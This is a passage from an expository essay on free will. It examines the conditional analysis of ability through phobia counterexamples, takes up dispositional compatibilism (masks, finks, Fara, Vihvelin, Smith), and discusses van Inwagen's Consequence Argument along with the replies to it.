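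Ruth can leave the house only by choosing to, and she cannot choose to, so she could not have gone out. To test the conditional, we look at the nearest worlds where she does choose to go out. They match ours until just before noon, when a few neurons fire differently and she makes the choice in spite of her dread. The door is open and her legs work, so she walks out. C □→ A is therefore true, and the analysis implies that she could have gone out, just as it would if she had no phobia.

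Kadri Vihvelin, a compatibilist, has questioned whether the conditional is true in such cases. Schlosser discusses her example of Petra, whose fear of wide open spaces leaves her unable even to try to walk outdoors. Critics assume that Petra would succeed if she tried, because they imagine her cured. Vihvelin objects that in the nearest worlds where Petra tries, she is still phobic and only "a tiny bit braver", and she fails. The conditional would then be false, as the analysis requires. Schlosser doubts that someone brave enough to form an effective intention to walk would be too frightened to walk.

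Vihvelin is right that we should not imagine the phobia away, but we did not do so when testing Ruth's case. Vihvelin's reply works for a phobia that would disrupt the walking as well as the choice. To save the analysis, she would have to show that no phobia could affect only the choice, which looks like a question for psychologists.

### The regress of choosing

An obvious response is to add that Ruth must also have been able to choose to go out. But if "she could have chosen" receives the same analysis, it means that she would have made the choice if she had chosen to make it. This is the first of the two senses Moore offered. Let C₁ be the choice to go out, C₂ the choice to make that choice, and so on:

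- She could have gone out: C₁ □→ A, and she could have made C₁.
- She could have made C₁: C₂ □→ C₁, and she could have made C₂.
- She could have made C₂: C₃ □→ C₂, and she could have made C₃.

The series of choices is endless, and this regress is vicious in an account of what Ruth's ability consists in. Whether she could have gone out depends on whether she could have made C₁, which depends on whether she could have made C₂, and so on, so the analysis never determines whether she could have gone out. An endless series is not a fault in itself. If Ruth stayed in, then it is true that she stayed in, true that this is true, and so on forever, but her staying in does not depend on these further truths. The regress of choices is also psychologically implausible, since people seldom choose to make a choice and never do so endlessly.

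One way to stop the regress is to give the ability to choose a different analysis from the ability to act. The conditional analysis would then no longer cover every ability, but it might survive as an account of bodily action.

This escape is harder for those who put "tried" in the if-clause. On a common view, trying to go out is just doing whatever one thinks is needed for going out. Trying is then the action itself, described in a way that leaves open whether it succeeds, and not a separate, earlier event. If so, asking whether Ruth can try is already asking whether she can act, and the analysis is circular.

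### Repairs

Donald Davidson concluded that the if-clause must not mention anything about which we could ask whether the person can do it. He proposed that a person can do something intentionally if she would do it given beliefs and desires that made it reasonable. Having a desire is not something one does, so the regress does not begin. If Ruth's phobia lets her want to go out but stops her from choosing to, Davidson's proposal gives the right answer, because she would stay in even with the desire. But her phobia might stop her from having the desire at all, as Danielle's condition does. Davidson's conditional would then be true, but Ruth would still be unable to go out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection using Lehrer's example of the sweets.

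Christopher Peacocke kept the conditional but added that the possibility of the agent's trying must be "close", meaning roughly that we could not safely rely on the agent not trying. A settled phobia makes Ruth very unlikely to try, so the revised analysis correctly counts her as unable to go out. The encyclopedia's counterexample is an aversion that comes and goes unpredictably. If Ruth's phobia is like that, it might easily have lifted by noon, so the possibility of her trying is close. But it has not lifted, so she still cannot go out at noon.

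In 2017 Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan added a different requirement, that the action be "practically available", meaning roughly that the agent could reasonably decide in favour of it, given her goals. Going out is not practically available to Ruth if she is too frightened even to consider it. But people can have phobias without knowing it. Ruth might think the matter over calmly, conclude that a walk would do her good, and only then find that she cannot bring herself to start.

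Adding a condition on trying raises a general difficulty. If the condition requires less than being able to try, a new kind of phobia can provide a counterexample. If it requires exactly that, and trying is acting, then the condition is already an account of being able to act, and the conditional is redundant.

Schlosser offers one account of acting and another of choosing, which he treats as forming an intention. An agent S is able to do A if:

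1. Doing A is in S's repertoire.
2. If S intended to do A, S would do it because of that intention.
3. S is able to intend to do A.

And S is able to intend to do A if:

4. Intending to do A is in S's repertoire.
5. In some range of nearby possible worlds, S has a reason to do A and intends to do it for that reason, while behaving with at least a minimum of consistency.

An agent's repertoire is everything she has the general ability to do. The regress stops at the fifth condition, because having a reason is not an action. Schlosser thinks we should not expect control over our reasons anyway, since our task is to respond to them.

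When Ruth has the phobia, intending to go out is not in her repertoire, so the fourth condition fails. The first condition also fails, because Schlosser holds that an action is in someone's repertoire only if the intention to do it is. The account therefore does not imply that she could have gone out. It does not strictly imply that she could not have, either, because Schlosser offers only sufficient conditions.

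The account also handles a second case of Lehrer's, in which the agent is able to choose. A demonic being has put a device in the agent's brain that paralyses him if he does not choose to act. Once paralysed, he cannot act, though it remains true that he would have acted if he had chosen to. Schlosser answers that paralysis removes the physical basis of the ability, so the action is no longer in the agent's repertoire.

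Schlosser's treatment of each of these cases depends on the agent's repertoire, a notion that is more problematic than it looks. A guitarist keeps the general ability to play while asleep. Schlosser, however, says that a woman in a coma has no intentions in her repertoire "at the time in question", so one must be able to lose a repertoire for a while. An incompatibilist may then ask why a causally determined agent who forms no intention to go out at noon still has that intention in her repertoire at noon. Schlosser replies that hardly any incompatibilist thinks determinism removes unexercised capacities. That is true of general abilities, but less clearly true of capacities so closely tied to a time.

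Sekatskaya and Schurz, in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, keep more of the agent's psychology fixed. They give each person a "personality frame", which includes her powers of reasoning, her skills, her stable character traits, her most basic desires and her desires about which desires should move her. In the first version of their account, an agent could have done otherwise if she does otherwise in some possible world where:

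- the laws are the same as ours, though the past is different;
- her personality frame is the same and does not change just before the action;
- her other desires differ only in ways that fit the frame;
- the external facts that were causally relevant to what she actually did are the same.

On this account, phobias are part of the frame. Ruth's phobia is therefore present in every world we may consider, and no desire that would get her out of the house is compatible with it, so she could not have gone out. Without the phobia, she would need only a slightly stronger wish for fresh air, so she could have gone out. A man in a coma has no working frame and therefore no alternatives. Jones, who hands his wallet to an armed robber, could not have refused, because his desire to stay alive belongs to his frame, although on the simple analysis he could have.

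These verdicts are attractive, but the one about the phobia assumes a lot. Sekatskaya and Schurz include only irresistible impulses in the frame and leave it to empirical research to determine which impulses are irresistible. But an irresistible impulse is one that a person is unable to resist, so we must know what Ruth is able to do before we can apply the account to her.

The last condition also seems to include the wrong worlds. Suppose again that Ruth has no phobia but her neighbour has secretly locked the door. The lock played no part in her actual decision to stay, so the condition does not hold it fixed. In some suitable world, then, the door is unlocked, Ruth wants some air and she goes out, which implies that she could have gone out of a locked house. Sekatskaya and Schurz could avoid this by also holding fixed whatever would have stopped her, but they would then again have to judge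 what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

### Whether the failure supports incompatibilism

It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. If the conditional analysis is correct, Ruth could have gone out even if determinism is true.
2. The conditional analysis is not correct.
3. Therefore, if determinism is true, Ruth could not have gone out.

The argument is invalid, because a mistaken theory of ability can still give the right answer about Ruth. The counterexamples also do not mention determinism, and a phobia would keep her indoors even if the laws of nature were probabilistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this independence from determinism makes the cases persuasive. An incompatibilist could object that the analysis goes wrong about everyone in a deterministic world, but no compatibilist would accept that as a premise. Both sides can accept the case of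 the red sweets because it does not depend on determinism, which is also why it cannot decide between them.

Austin went further. He said that the arguments he had examined failed to reconcile determinism with what we ordinarily say people could have done, and that in failing they "go some way to show" that the two are inconsistent. But the failure of two attempts is weak evidence that none can succeed. In a 1971 article also called *Ifs and Cans*, Pears thought that Austin's lecture contributed little to the problem of free will. Sekatskaya and Schurz say that incompatibilists need an independent argument, and that the Consequence Argument is meant to provide it.

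The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that the failure of the conditional analysis at least moves the burden of proof onto compatibilists, since determinism appears to remove alternatives and compatibilists have lost their best-known explanation of why it does not. That is fair, but incompatibilists also need to explain what "could" means. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, argues that nobody can settle whether determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise without first understanding what it is to be able to do anything.

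The phobia does give incompatibilists a useful comparison. Ruth with the phobia would have gone out if she had chosen to, but she could not choose to. If determinism is true, Ruth without the phobia would also have gone out if she had chosen to, and the past and the laws ruled out that choice as well. A compatibilist who says that only the first Ruth was unable to go out has to point to a difference between them. One difference is that the phobia would have kept Ruth indoors however good her reasons for leaving, whereas without it she would have gone out if a friend had called from the street. This difference exists whether or not determinism is true, but incompatibilists deny that it is enough to make the second Ruth able to go out on a day when no friend called.

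## Abilities as dispositions

The conditional analysis fails in two ways. Austin's golfer could have holed the putt although he tried and missed, and Ruth, who has a phobia, could not go out although she would have if she had chosen to. The compatibilists Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara replied that conditionals fail in similar ways as definitions of dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. Nobody concludes from this that glasses are not fragile, or that determinism would make them unbreakable. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, calls the three "dispositional compatibilists". They think earlier compatibilists were right to treat abilities as dispositions but had a poor theory of dispositions.

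### Masks and finks

The simple theory of fragility has the same form as the conditional analysis of ability:

x is fragile if and only if: someone strikes x □→ x breaks.

A glass packed in foam is a counterexample to the theory because it is still fragile but would not break if someone struck it. The packing is a mask, which means it prevents the disposition from manifesting without removing it. Similarly, in an example of Fara's, wood in a vacuum chamber is still disposed to burn when heated, though it will not burn there. There are also counterexamples in the other direction. A concrete block attached to a bomb that any blow would set off would break if someone struck it, but it is not fragile.

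Other dispositions vanish when tested. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, describe a live wire with a safety device that would turn it off as soon as anyone touched it. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but would not if someone touched it. Philosophers call the disposition "finkish" and the device a fink. An opposite device could turn on a dead wire as soon as someone touched it, so the wire would conduct if touched, even though it lacks the disposition until then. C. B. Martin used finks to refute the simple theory, and Lewis wrote in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that the refutation had long been folklore among philosophers before it appeared in print.

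In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter matches these cases to the objections to the conditional analysis. In her version of Austin's example, a gust of wind blows the ball off course and so masks the golfer's ability to hole the putt. Lehrer's man with the aversion to red sweets resembles the dead wire, because he would gain the ability to take one only if he also gained the ability to choose to take one.

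### Lewis's repair

Lewis saw that a disposition is finkish when the property underlying it would change under the test. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* (2018) illustrates this with a sorcerer who would alter the composition of a glass if anyone struck it, so that it would not break. Lewis's remedy was to hold the underlying property fixed. Slightly simplified, a thing x is disposed at time t to respond to stimulus s by doing r if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t and, for some later time t′:

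(x undergoes s at t and keeps B until t′) □→ (s and x's having B together cause x to do r).

An intrinsic property depends only on what the thing itself is like. For the glass, B is its molecular structure. If someone struck the glass and it kept that structure, it would break, so it is fragile despite the sorcerer. The dead wire has no such property, since it would conduct only after the device had changed it.

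Lewis's analysis deals with finks but not with masks, because a glass protected by packing keeps its structure and still does not break when struck. Lewis thought we should describe the stimulus more carefully. A poison, for example, is disposed to kill people who swallow it without its antidote. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman pointed out that some exceptions involve no interference at all. A fragile glass may have one strong spot, and a sturdy brick may have one weak spot. They proposed that a thing has a disposition if it gives the response in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which it undergoes the stimulus.

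### The accounts of Fara, Vihvelin and Smith

Fara holds that someone is able to do A in certain circumstances if and only if she is disposed, in those circumstances, to do A when she tries. He explains dispositions by what a thing generally does rather than by Lewis's conditional. A fragile glass generally breaks when something strikes it, and Ruth generally goes out when she tries to, so an occasional failure does not show that either lacks the disposition.

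Vihvelin holds that an ability to act is a disposition or a bundle of dispositions. In her 2013 book, she separates three things people call abilities. Kittle, in *Abilities to do otherwise*, explains them using two equally good cyclists, Selene and Tom. Tom has just finished a bottle of vodka. Both have the skill to ride, but what Vihvelin calls the narrow ability also requires the physical and psychological capacity to use that skill, which only Selene has. If Selene is locked in her house, she keeps the narrow ability but loses the wide ability, which also requires an opportunity to ride.

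Clarke, in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, sets out Vihvelin's definition of the narrow abilities that people exercise by trying. Applied to Ruth, it says that she has the narrow ability at noon to go out if and only if she then has some intrinsic property B that meets the following condition:

- Take the test cases in which she tries at noon to go out and keeps B for long enough.
- In a suitable proportion of them, her trying and her having B together cause her to go out.

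A test case is a situation suitable for finding out whether someone has the ability. To test whether Selene can ride a bicycle, for example, we need a bicycle, somewhere to ride it and nobody trying to knock her off. Under the definition, someone with the ability need only succeed in a suitable proportion of test cases, so a good golfer can miss some putts and still have the ability to make them.

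Smith focuses more on the beliefs and desires that lead to action. As Whittle reports his view, a free and responsible person has the capacities to form the right beliefs about what is worth doing and to bring her desires into line with them. In his main example, John goes blank when someone asks him a hard question after a philosophy talk. A little later, he realises what he should have said, though he has learned nothing new and hasn't thought about the question since. Smith concludes that John could have thought of the answer at the time.

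For Smith, John could have given the right answer because of many counterfactuals, not a single one. He gives the right answer in many nearby possible worlds, where the question or the occasion is slightly different. One underlying structure explains all these successes, and he has that structure in the actual world too. Smith applies the same test to a woman who drinks recklessly because she thinks another drink is worth the risk. She could have judged better if she does judge, in slightly different circumstances, that she should refuse similar drinks.

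### Why determinism removes no dispositions

A lump of sugar that never gets wet is still soluble. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws may have settled that nobody would ever put this lump in water, but that does not change its structure or what water would do to it. A dispositional compatibilist applies the same reasoning to Ruth without her phobia:

1. Ruth's ability to go out is a disposition, or a bundle of dispositions, to go out if she tries.
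2. Whether she has these dispositions depends on her intrinsic properties and the laws of nature.
3. Determinism does not imply that she lacks the relevant properties whenever she stays in.
4. Therefore, she can have the ability at noon even if P and L entail that she stays in.

Vihvelin extends the argument to wide abilities. Determinism does not imply that whenever someone fails to drive to the shop for milk, the car has broken down or the shop is closed. These accounts also explain why Ruth's ability to go out does not give her power over the past. She is disposed to go out when she tries, but she has no properties that would enable her to change the past or the laws, whatever she tried. Against Frankfurt, the three philosophers argue that an intervener who merely stands by does not remove an agent's ability to do otherwise, though Fara treats the intervener as a mask and Vihvelin treats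 him as a fink.

### Ruth's phobia again

Lewis's repair does not settle the case of Ruth's phobia. Vetter and Jaster distinguish two ways in which a coma might stop a woman called Betty from raising her arm. It might disable the mechanism that leads from trying to moving, in which case she loses the disposition to raise her arm when she tries. Or it might leave that mechanism intact and only prevent her from trying. Ruth's phobia works in the second way. Her legs and nerves are in order, so she has a property that would take her out of the house if she kept it and tried to go. She therefore has the disposition to go out when she tries, but she cannot go out.

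Fara replies that nothing is disposed to behave a certain way in conditions it cannot be in. He thinks a rubber ball nailed to a wall, which nobody can drop, is not disposed to bounce when dropped. Likewise, Ruth cannot try to go out, so she is not disposed to go out when she tries. As Vetter and Jaster report, Clarke objected in 2009 that salt would then stop being soluble whenever someone sealed it in an unbreakable container. Fara's reply also depends on a sense of "cannot" that he does not explain. He admits that it is hard to specify the sense in which people with phobias cannot face their fears, and an incompatibilist may say that if determinism is true, Ruth cannot try to go out even without her phobia.

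Vihvelin responds by dividing the ability in two. She says that Lehrer's man has a paralysed will but not a paralysed body. He is able to take a red sweet as a result of choosing to, but he is unable to choose, for reasons, to take one. Similarly, Ruth is able to carry out a choice to leave but unable to make it. Whether it is right to say that she "can" leave depends on which ability the speaker means. The ability to choose for reasons is itself a bundle that includes dispositions to reason about what to do and to form intentions in response to one's desires and beliefs.

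Vetter and Jaster think this shifts the problem without solving it. They imagine that Betty's coma stops her from having any mental states but leaves intact every mechanism that would lead from one mental state to another. She then has all the dispositions needed to add 279 and 315 in her head, but in an important sense she is not able to do the sum. Having an ability requires being able to start the action, while a disposition can remain even if nothing could ever trigger it.

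Smith's account seems to fit Ruth better. In nearby worlds where she has somewhat better reasons for going out, the phobia still keeps her in, so she lacks the capacity to act on those reasons. Without the phobia, she goes out in many such worlds. But Smith also tells us to ignore worlds that contain masks. As Whittle objects, Smith needs a reason for saying that a phobia removes a capacity rather than merely masking it.

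### Agents who cannot try

Clarke raises the problem about trying with an example that involves no fear or illness. A medieval knight who is awake and healthy cannot look for an iPhone, because he has no idea what one is and so cannot intend to look for one. Yet he might well look for one if he tried, and Clarke sees no reason why he would fail to meet Vihvelin's definition.

Vihvelin denies that an ability to do something always requires an ability to try to do it. She says that a vase can be disposed to break when struck without being disposed to be struck, and that an animal or a young child may be able to do things without being able to choose whether to do them. This prevents a regress of abilities to choose. Clarke suspects that even the vase has some disposition to be struck, for example if someone throws a rock at it. But he thinks the knight example shows that some abilities to act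 require a power to try, even if Vihvelin is right about vases.

The definition also leaves out the ability that matters most in Ruth's case, the ability to decide to go out. People do not usually make such a decision by first trying to make it, so the ability to make it is not a disposition to do so when one tries. Vihvelin does not claim that her definition covers every ability, but a compatibilist needs some account of the ability to decide.

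The clause in Vihvelin's definition that holds the underlying property fixed correctly counts the sorcerer's glass as fragile, but it creates another difficulty. In Clarke's example, Sam has normal strength, but a nerve bundle leading to his right shoulder is loose and would disconnect if he tried to raise his arm. If he tried and the nerves stayed connected, the arm would go up. The definition therefore seems to imply that he has the narrow ability to raise his arm, which is plainly wrong.

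Other cases suggest that people can have an ability without the matching disposition. Usain Bolt was able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but when he tried he almost always took longer. In an example of Vetter's, a brilliant poet tries for days to write a poem and fails, and then one comes to her while she is doing the dishes. Fara allows for indirect ways of trying, such as doing long division in one's head to fall asleep. Vetter replies that a deaf man could then "try" to hear by having an operation, but even if the operation would work, he is not able to hear now. These are good objections to a general theory of ability, but weaker objections to compatibilism, since Ruth reliably goes out of an open door when she tries.

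Clarke's more basic doubt is whether having dispositions could make it up to Ruth whether she goes out. Whether a vase breaks depends on the blow and on the vase's fragility, but it is never up to the vase. Vihvelin answers that we have control because our dispositions are those of creatures with minds, who can weigh ends, make plans and criticise their own motives. Clarke agrees that this difference matters but has the same doubt about these dispositions, since whether they manifest also depends on earlier events, and perhaps on chance. As he says, determinism is not the source of this problem, so libertarians need an answer to it too.

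### What someone could have done at that moment

Whittle mainly objects that the dispositional accounts secure only general abilities, which she calls "global", and not the "local" ability to do something in particular circumstances. Incompatibilists never denied that we have general abilities. Van Inwagen wrote in 1983 that determinism is certainly irrelevant to whether someone is a French-speaker, though it may be relevant to whether she can speak French on a particular occasion.

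Whittle argues that judgements of responsibility follow local rather than general ability. Ben, an excellent swimmer, watches a child drown while he is tied to a chair. He still has the general ability to swim, but we do not blame him. Olive was conditioned in a concentration camp to obey almost any order. She can disobey only Derek, and she knows this. If she smashes some windows on Derek's orders, we can hold her responsible even though she has no general ability to disobey.

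On Vihvelin's 2013 account, free will requires wide abilities, and Ben lacks the wide ability to swim because he has no opportunity to do so. Whittle's charge is therefore too strong if it means that every dispositional account ignores the agent's surroundings. It is more convincing about the agent's inner state. Suppose that Stella decides to steal after careful thought. She has no mental disorder, nobody is coercing her, and she has often refrained on similar occasions. But determinism is true, and Stella has a neurological property, P\*, such that by a law of nature anyone with it decides to steal in circumstances like hers. A dispositional compatibilist will say that P\* only masks her ability to decide against stealing, while an incompatibilist will say that P\* removes this ability, as a phobia would. Whittle finds nothing in the dispositional accounts to show which of them is right.

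As with Ruth, a compatibilist can answer that better reasons would probably have changed Stella's decision but would not have overcome a phobia. Smith's range of nearby worlds captures this difference well, but the incompatibilist is asking what Stella could have done with the reasons she had.

Kittle traces the difficulty to the idea that there is a single ability for each type of action. He holds that an ability is partly defined by a set of circumstances, so there are many abilities to run or to go out. Rachel can run on slopes of up to 5 per cent at temperatures between 0 and 32 degrees, because she succeeds in enough of those conditions. But she has a knee injury that flares up on the steepest slopes, so she lacks the narrower ability to run up a slope of exactly 5 per cent. When she stands at the bottom of such a slope, both abilities are relevant to her situation. Kittle argues that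 the one defined by more detailed circumstances takes precedence, so Rachel cannot run up the slope even though she has a broader ability whose range includes it.

This also creates a problem for the notion of a test case, because we have to know which circumstances an ability covers before we can say whether something masks it. A loud noise masks the ability to memorise a pack of cards in silence. But failing to memorise the cards when there is noise is evidence that someone lacks the ability to memorise them whether or not it is quiet.

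Kittle's rule gives the right result about Rachel, but it needs a limit. If determinism is true and the circumstances include the entire past and all the laws of nature, they exclude Ruth's even trying to go out. No test cases will be left, and no one will ever have been able to do anything she did not do. An incompatibilist accepts that result, but a compatibilist has to stop adding detail before that point and explain why a knee injury counts while the complete state of Ruth's brain does not.

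Ben also retained a general ability, so retaining one shows very little by itself about what someone could have done at a particular moment. We learn more about Ruth if we add that she was awake and sober, had no phobia and had a clear opportunity. She then had the competence, the capacity and the occasion to go out, and determinism does not take any of these away. This refutes the claim that determinism would put all of us in the position of a prisoner or a person with a phobia. It does not prove that Ruth could have gone out at noon with the past and her state of mind exactly as they were. To say that she could have, in the sense that matters, a compatibilist must argue that some of those facts may vary when we ask what she could have done. The theory of dispositions cannot provide that argument, because we have already decided which facts may vary when we choose the test cases.

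## The Consequence Argument

Incompatibilists think we must hold the past and the laws of nature fixed when we ask what Ruth could have done. The Consequence Argument starts from the premise that nobody can do anything about the remote past or the laws. If determinism is true, Ruth's staying at home is a consequence of the two together, so nobody, including Ruth, can do anything about that either. Carl Ginet published a first version in 1966, and van Inwagen published another in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975). Philosophers have mostly discussed the third of three versions in van Inwagen's 1983 book, *An Essay on Free Will*.

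### The derivation

Van Inwagen introduced the symbol N to express a lack of choice. "Np" means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The symbol □, when no arrow follows it directly, means "necessarily". The argument uses two rules:

- Rule Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Rule Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

According to Alpha, nobody has a choice about a necessary truth, such as that seven and five make twelve. According to Beta, if nobody has a choice about one truth, and nobody has a choice about the fact that if it is true then so is a second, then nobody has a choice about the second. For example, suppose nobody has a choice about whether a storm will hit an island tonight, or about whether the island's bridge will fall if the storm hits. It seems to follow that nobody has a choice about whether the bridge will fall.

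Let P again describe the universe in the remote past, before there were any people. Let L be the conjunction of the laws of nature, and let Q be the truth that Ruth stays at home at noon.

1. □((P ∧ L) → Q). This follows from determinism, since the past and the laws together entail whatever happens later.
2. □(P → (L → Q)). This is line 1 in a different form. "If P and L, then Q" is equivalent to "if P, then if L, then Q".
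3. N(P → (L → Q)). Line 2 states a necessary truth, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it.
4. NP. This premise is the fixity of the past. Nobody has a choice about what the universe was like before there were people.
5. N(L → Q). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. This premise is the fixity of the laws. Nobody has a choice about what the laws of nature are.
7. NQ. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by Beta. Nobody, including Ruth, ever had a choice about whether she would stay at home.

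Any other truth about what people do could replace Q, so if determinism is true, nobody has ever had a choice about anything. Only line 1 depends on determinism, and libertarians reject that line. Defenders of self-governance accounts can accept the whole argument, but defenders of ability accounts have to reject Alpha, Beta or one of the two premises, and hardly anyone rejects Alpha.

### The untossed coin

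Van Inwagen admitted in 1983 that he could not derive Beta from any generally accepted rule, so he relied on its intuitive appeal. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Beta is invalid. They first pointed out that Alpha and Beta together yield a principle called agglomeration, which allows us to infer N(p ∧ q) from Np and Nq:

1. □(p → (q → (p ∧ q))). This is a truth of logic.
2. N(p → (q → (p ∧ q))), by Alpha.
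3. If Np, then N(q → (p ∧ q)), by Beta.
4. If Nq as well, then N(p ∧ q), by Beta again.

Suppose that someone has a coin in her hand and could toss it, but doesn't. Let p be the truth that the coin does not land heads, and q the truth that it does not land tails. Neither she nor anyone else could have made the coin land heads, because nobody has control over how it falls. So nobody had a choice about p, and for the same reason nobody had a choice about q. But she could have made "p and q" false by tossing the coin, since it would then have landed heads or tails. Np and Nq are therefore true but N(p ∧ q) is false, which means that agglomeration fails. Since Alpha seems beyond doubt, Beta must be the invalid rule.

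A compatibilist could treat the past and the laws as McKay and Johnson treat heads and tails. If determinism is true, either P or L would have been false had Ruth gone out. Perhaps nothing she could have done would definitely have made P false, and nothing she could have done would definitely have made L false, but she could still have done something that would have made one or the other false.

### Stronger readings of "no choice"

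Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the meaning of N. *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'* describes his 2000 proposal, which uses the idea of "exact access". A person has exact access to a range of possibilities if she can ensure that one of them comes about but cannot ensure anything more definite. The person with the coin has exact access to its landing heads or tails, but not to its landing heads. Np now means that p is true throughout every range to which anyone has, or ever had, exact access. Since the coin lands heads in some of the possibilities open to her, Np is false and the counterexample no longer works. Lynne Baker objected that on this reading the only range to which anyone has exact access contains just the actual world. If she is right, nobody ever has a choice about anything, whether or not determinism is true.

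Van Inwagen later gave a simpler definition. It is equivalent, as Hausmann (2025) notes in *How to Make Beta Better*, to one that Michael Huemer had proposed in 2000. In Huemer's version, Np means roughly that p is true no matter what anyone does:

Np is true if and only if p is true and, for every action A that anyone is or ever was able to perform, p would be true if someone performed A (A □→ p).

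In van Inwagen's version, Np means that p is true and nobody was ever able to do anything such that, if she had done it, p might have been false. This agrees with the version on which p is true and would still have been true whatever anyone had done that she was able to do, because on Lewis's account p might have been false exactly when it is not the case that p would still have been true. If p is the proposition that the coin did not land heads, Np is false on this reading too, because the coin might have landed heads if someone had tossed it.

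We can also now prove Beta. Suppose Np and N(p → q) are both true, and take any action that someone is able to perform. At the nearest worlds where she performs it, p and p → q are both true, so q is true. Since this holds for every such action, and q is also true in the actual world, Nq follows. Van Inwagen is less sure of the new rule than he once was of the old one, but Hausmann, who gives a formal proof from general principles about counterfactuals, thinks he should be more confident. Critics also accept the point. Beebee (2002), in *Reply to Huemer on the Consequence Argument*, grants that the argument is valid on Huemer's reading and disputes only his defence of the premises.

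The argument survives the coin example, but it now needs stronger premises. It must assume that nobody could do anything such that L even might have been false, rather than just that nobody could do anything that would have made L false. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* strengthens only the premise about the past. Suppose P would still have been true no matter what anyone did, and suppose Ruth was able to go out. If she had gone out, P would still have been true, and since P and L together exclude her going out, L would have been false. So the weaker premise about L, that nobody could do anything that would have made it false, is enough to show that she was not able to go out.

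In *Ginet's Principle* (2025), van Inwagen makes the argument without N or Beta. He calls a world a "might-world" if someone is able to do something such that, if she did it, that world might be the actual one. He assumes that every might-world has our laws of nature and is exactly like our world at some moment. If determinism is true, only the actual world meets both conditions, so nobody is able to do anything except what she actually does.

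These repairs fix the argument's logic but make it less appealing. It is obvious that nobody has a choice about the laws of nature, in the ordinary sense of those words. It is less obvious that the laws would still have held if people had done any of the things they were able to do. The technical definition can also stray far from ordinary usage. In Hausmann's example, a barber who shaves himself counts as able to make false any proposition that is already false, including that two and two make five. This does not damage the argument, because P and L are true, but it shows that we cannot simply apply our intuitions about "having a choice" to the new premises.

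### Slote on powerlessness and choice

Michael Slote had attacked the transfer of powerlessness on different grounds. He argued in *Selective necessity and the free will problem* (1982) that some kinds of necessity are "selective", meaning that they apply to a thing only if it came about in a certain way. According to a passage quoted in *Power Necessity*, he thought that anyone who relies on Beta tacitly assumes that N obeys agglomeration and that, if N holds of a truth, it also holds of whatever that truth logically implies.

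Other notions lack these features. Suppose that two friends meet at a bank, each sent there by a different employer. It is no accident that the first is there and no accident that the second is there, but it is an accident that they are both there. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare compare Slote's view with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which someone can know that she is in Cambridge, and know that this implies she is not a brain in a vat on Mars, without knowing that she is not one.

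Slote thought that the past is unavoidable for us because our present desires and decisions contributed nothing to it, and that the same is true of the laws. But Ruth stayed at home because she decided to, even if determinism is true. On this view, our reason for calling her powerless over the past and the laws does not apply to what she does at noon, so her powerlessness does not transfer to it.

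Van Inwagen defended his reasoning against Slote in *Modal Inference and the Free-Will Problem*, and on Huemer's reading of N the transfer is now provable. A follower of Slote can accept the proof but say that N, so defined, no longer expresses the ordinary sense in which the past is beyond our control. Slote faces a harder problem, because a phobia can also work through an agent's desires and decisions. When Ruth has the phobia, she decides to stay in because she dreads the outdoors, yet she could not have gone out. Slote therefore needs to say which decisions leave a person with a choice about what she does.

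### Lewis on the laws

Lewis replied to van Inwagen in 1981 in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen himself considers it the finest essay ever written in defence of compatibilism. On his account of counterfactuals, if Ruth had gone out, a small miracle would have occurred shortly before noon, so some law in L would have been false. He distinguished two claims that someone might make about her:

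- Weak: Ruth was able to do something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been broken.
- Strong: Ruth was able to break a law.

The strong claim would be true only if she could do something that itself broke a law, such as throwing a stone faster than light, or that caused something else to break one. Lewis agreed that nobody can do such things. But walking through an open door doesn't break a law or cause anything else to break one. The miracle would have been the unusual firing of a few neurons before she left, and her leaving would have been its effect and not its cause. A compatibilist therefore needs to accept only the weak claim.

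This distinction makes the premise NL ambiguous. If it means that nobody could have acted so that a law would have been false, Lewis rejects it. If it means that nobody could have done anything that would itself have been, or caused, a breach of a law, he accepts it, but then the argument is invalid. Ruth's going out is consistent with P alone and with L alone, but not with both together. It is also consistent with "if L, then Q", since that would be true if L were false. So on the second reading, lines 5 and 6 are both true, and line 7 is false if she was able to go out.

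Van Inwagen answered in 2004 that even the weak claim is incredible, because it gives ordinary people the power to work miracles, and he develops this answer in *Ginet's Principle*. If he claimed that he could be in Jerusalem thirty seconds from now, he would be claiming a miraculous power. Yet no law of nature forbids his being there then, since in some possible worlds with our laws he set out some time ago. So an ability can be miraculous even if exercising it would not itself break a law. Suppose that at five o'clock the past and the laws already settle that Tim will drink a third martini at 7.07. According to van Inwagen, anyone who says that Tim can stop at two has to say that Tim can do something he will do only if something causally impossible happens first.

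Van Inwagen adds a puzzle about promising. Suppose you are a compatibilist who believes in determinism, and you know that next week you will answer "Yes" to an important question unless something causally impossible happens. A friend whose life depends on the answer begs you to promise to say "No". You would refuse, saying that you could not keep the promise. But your own theory implies that you are able to say "No", so why not promise? Van Inwagen is not sure what a compatibilist should answer. One possible answer is that you can promise honestly only if you believe you will keep the promise, and being able to keep it is not enough. Someone who knows she will be too lazy to write a letter should not promise to write it, even if she is able to.

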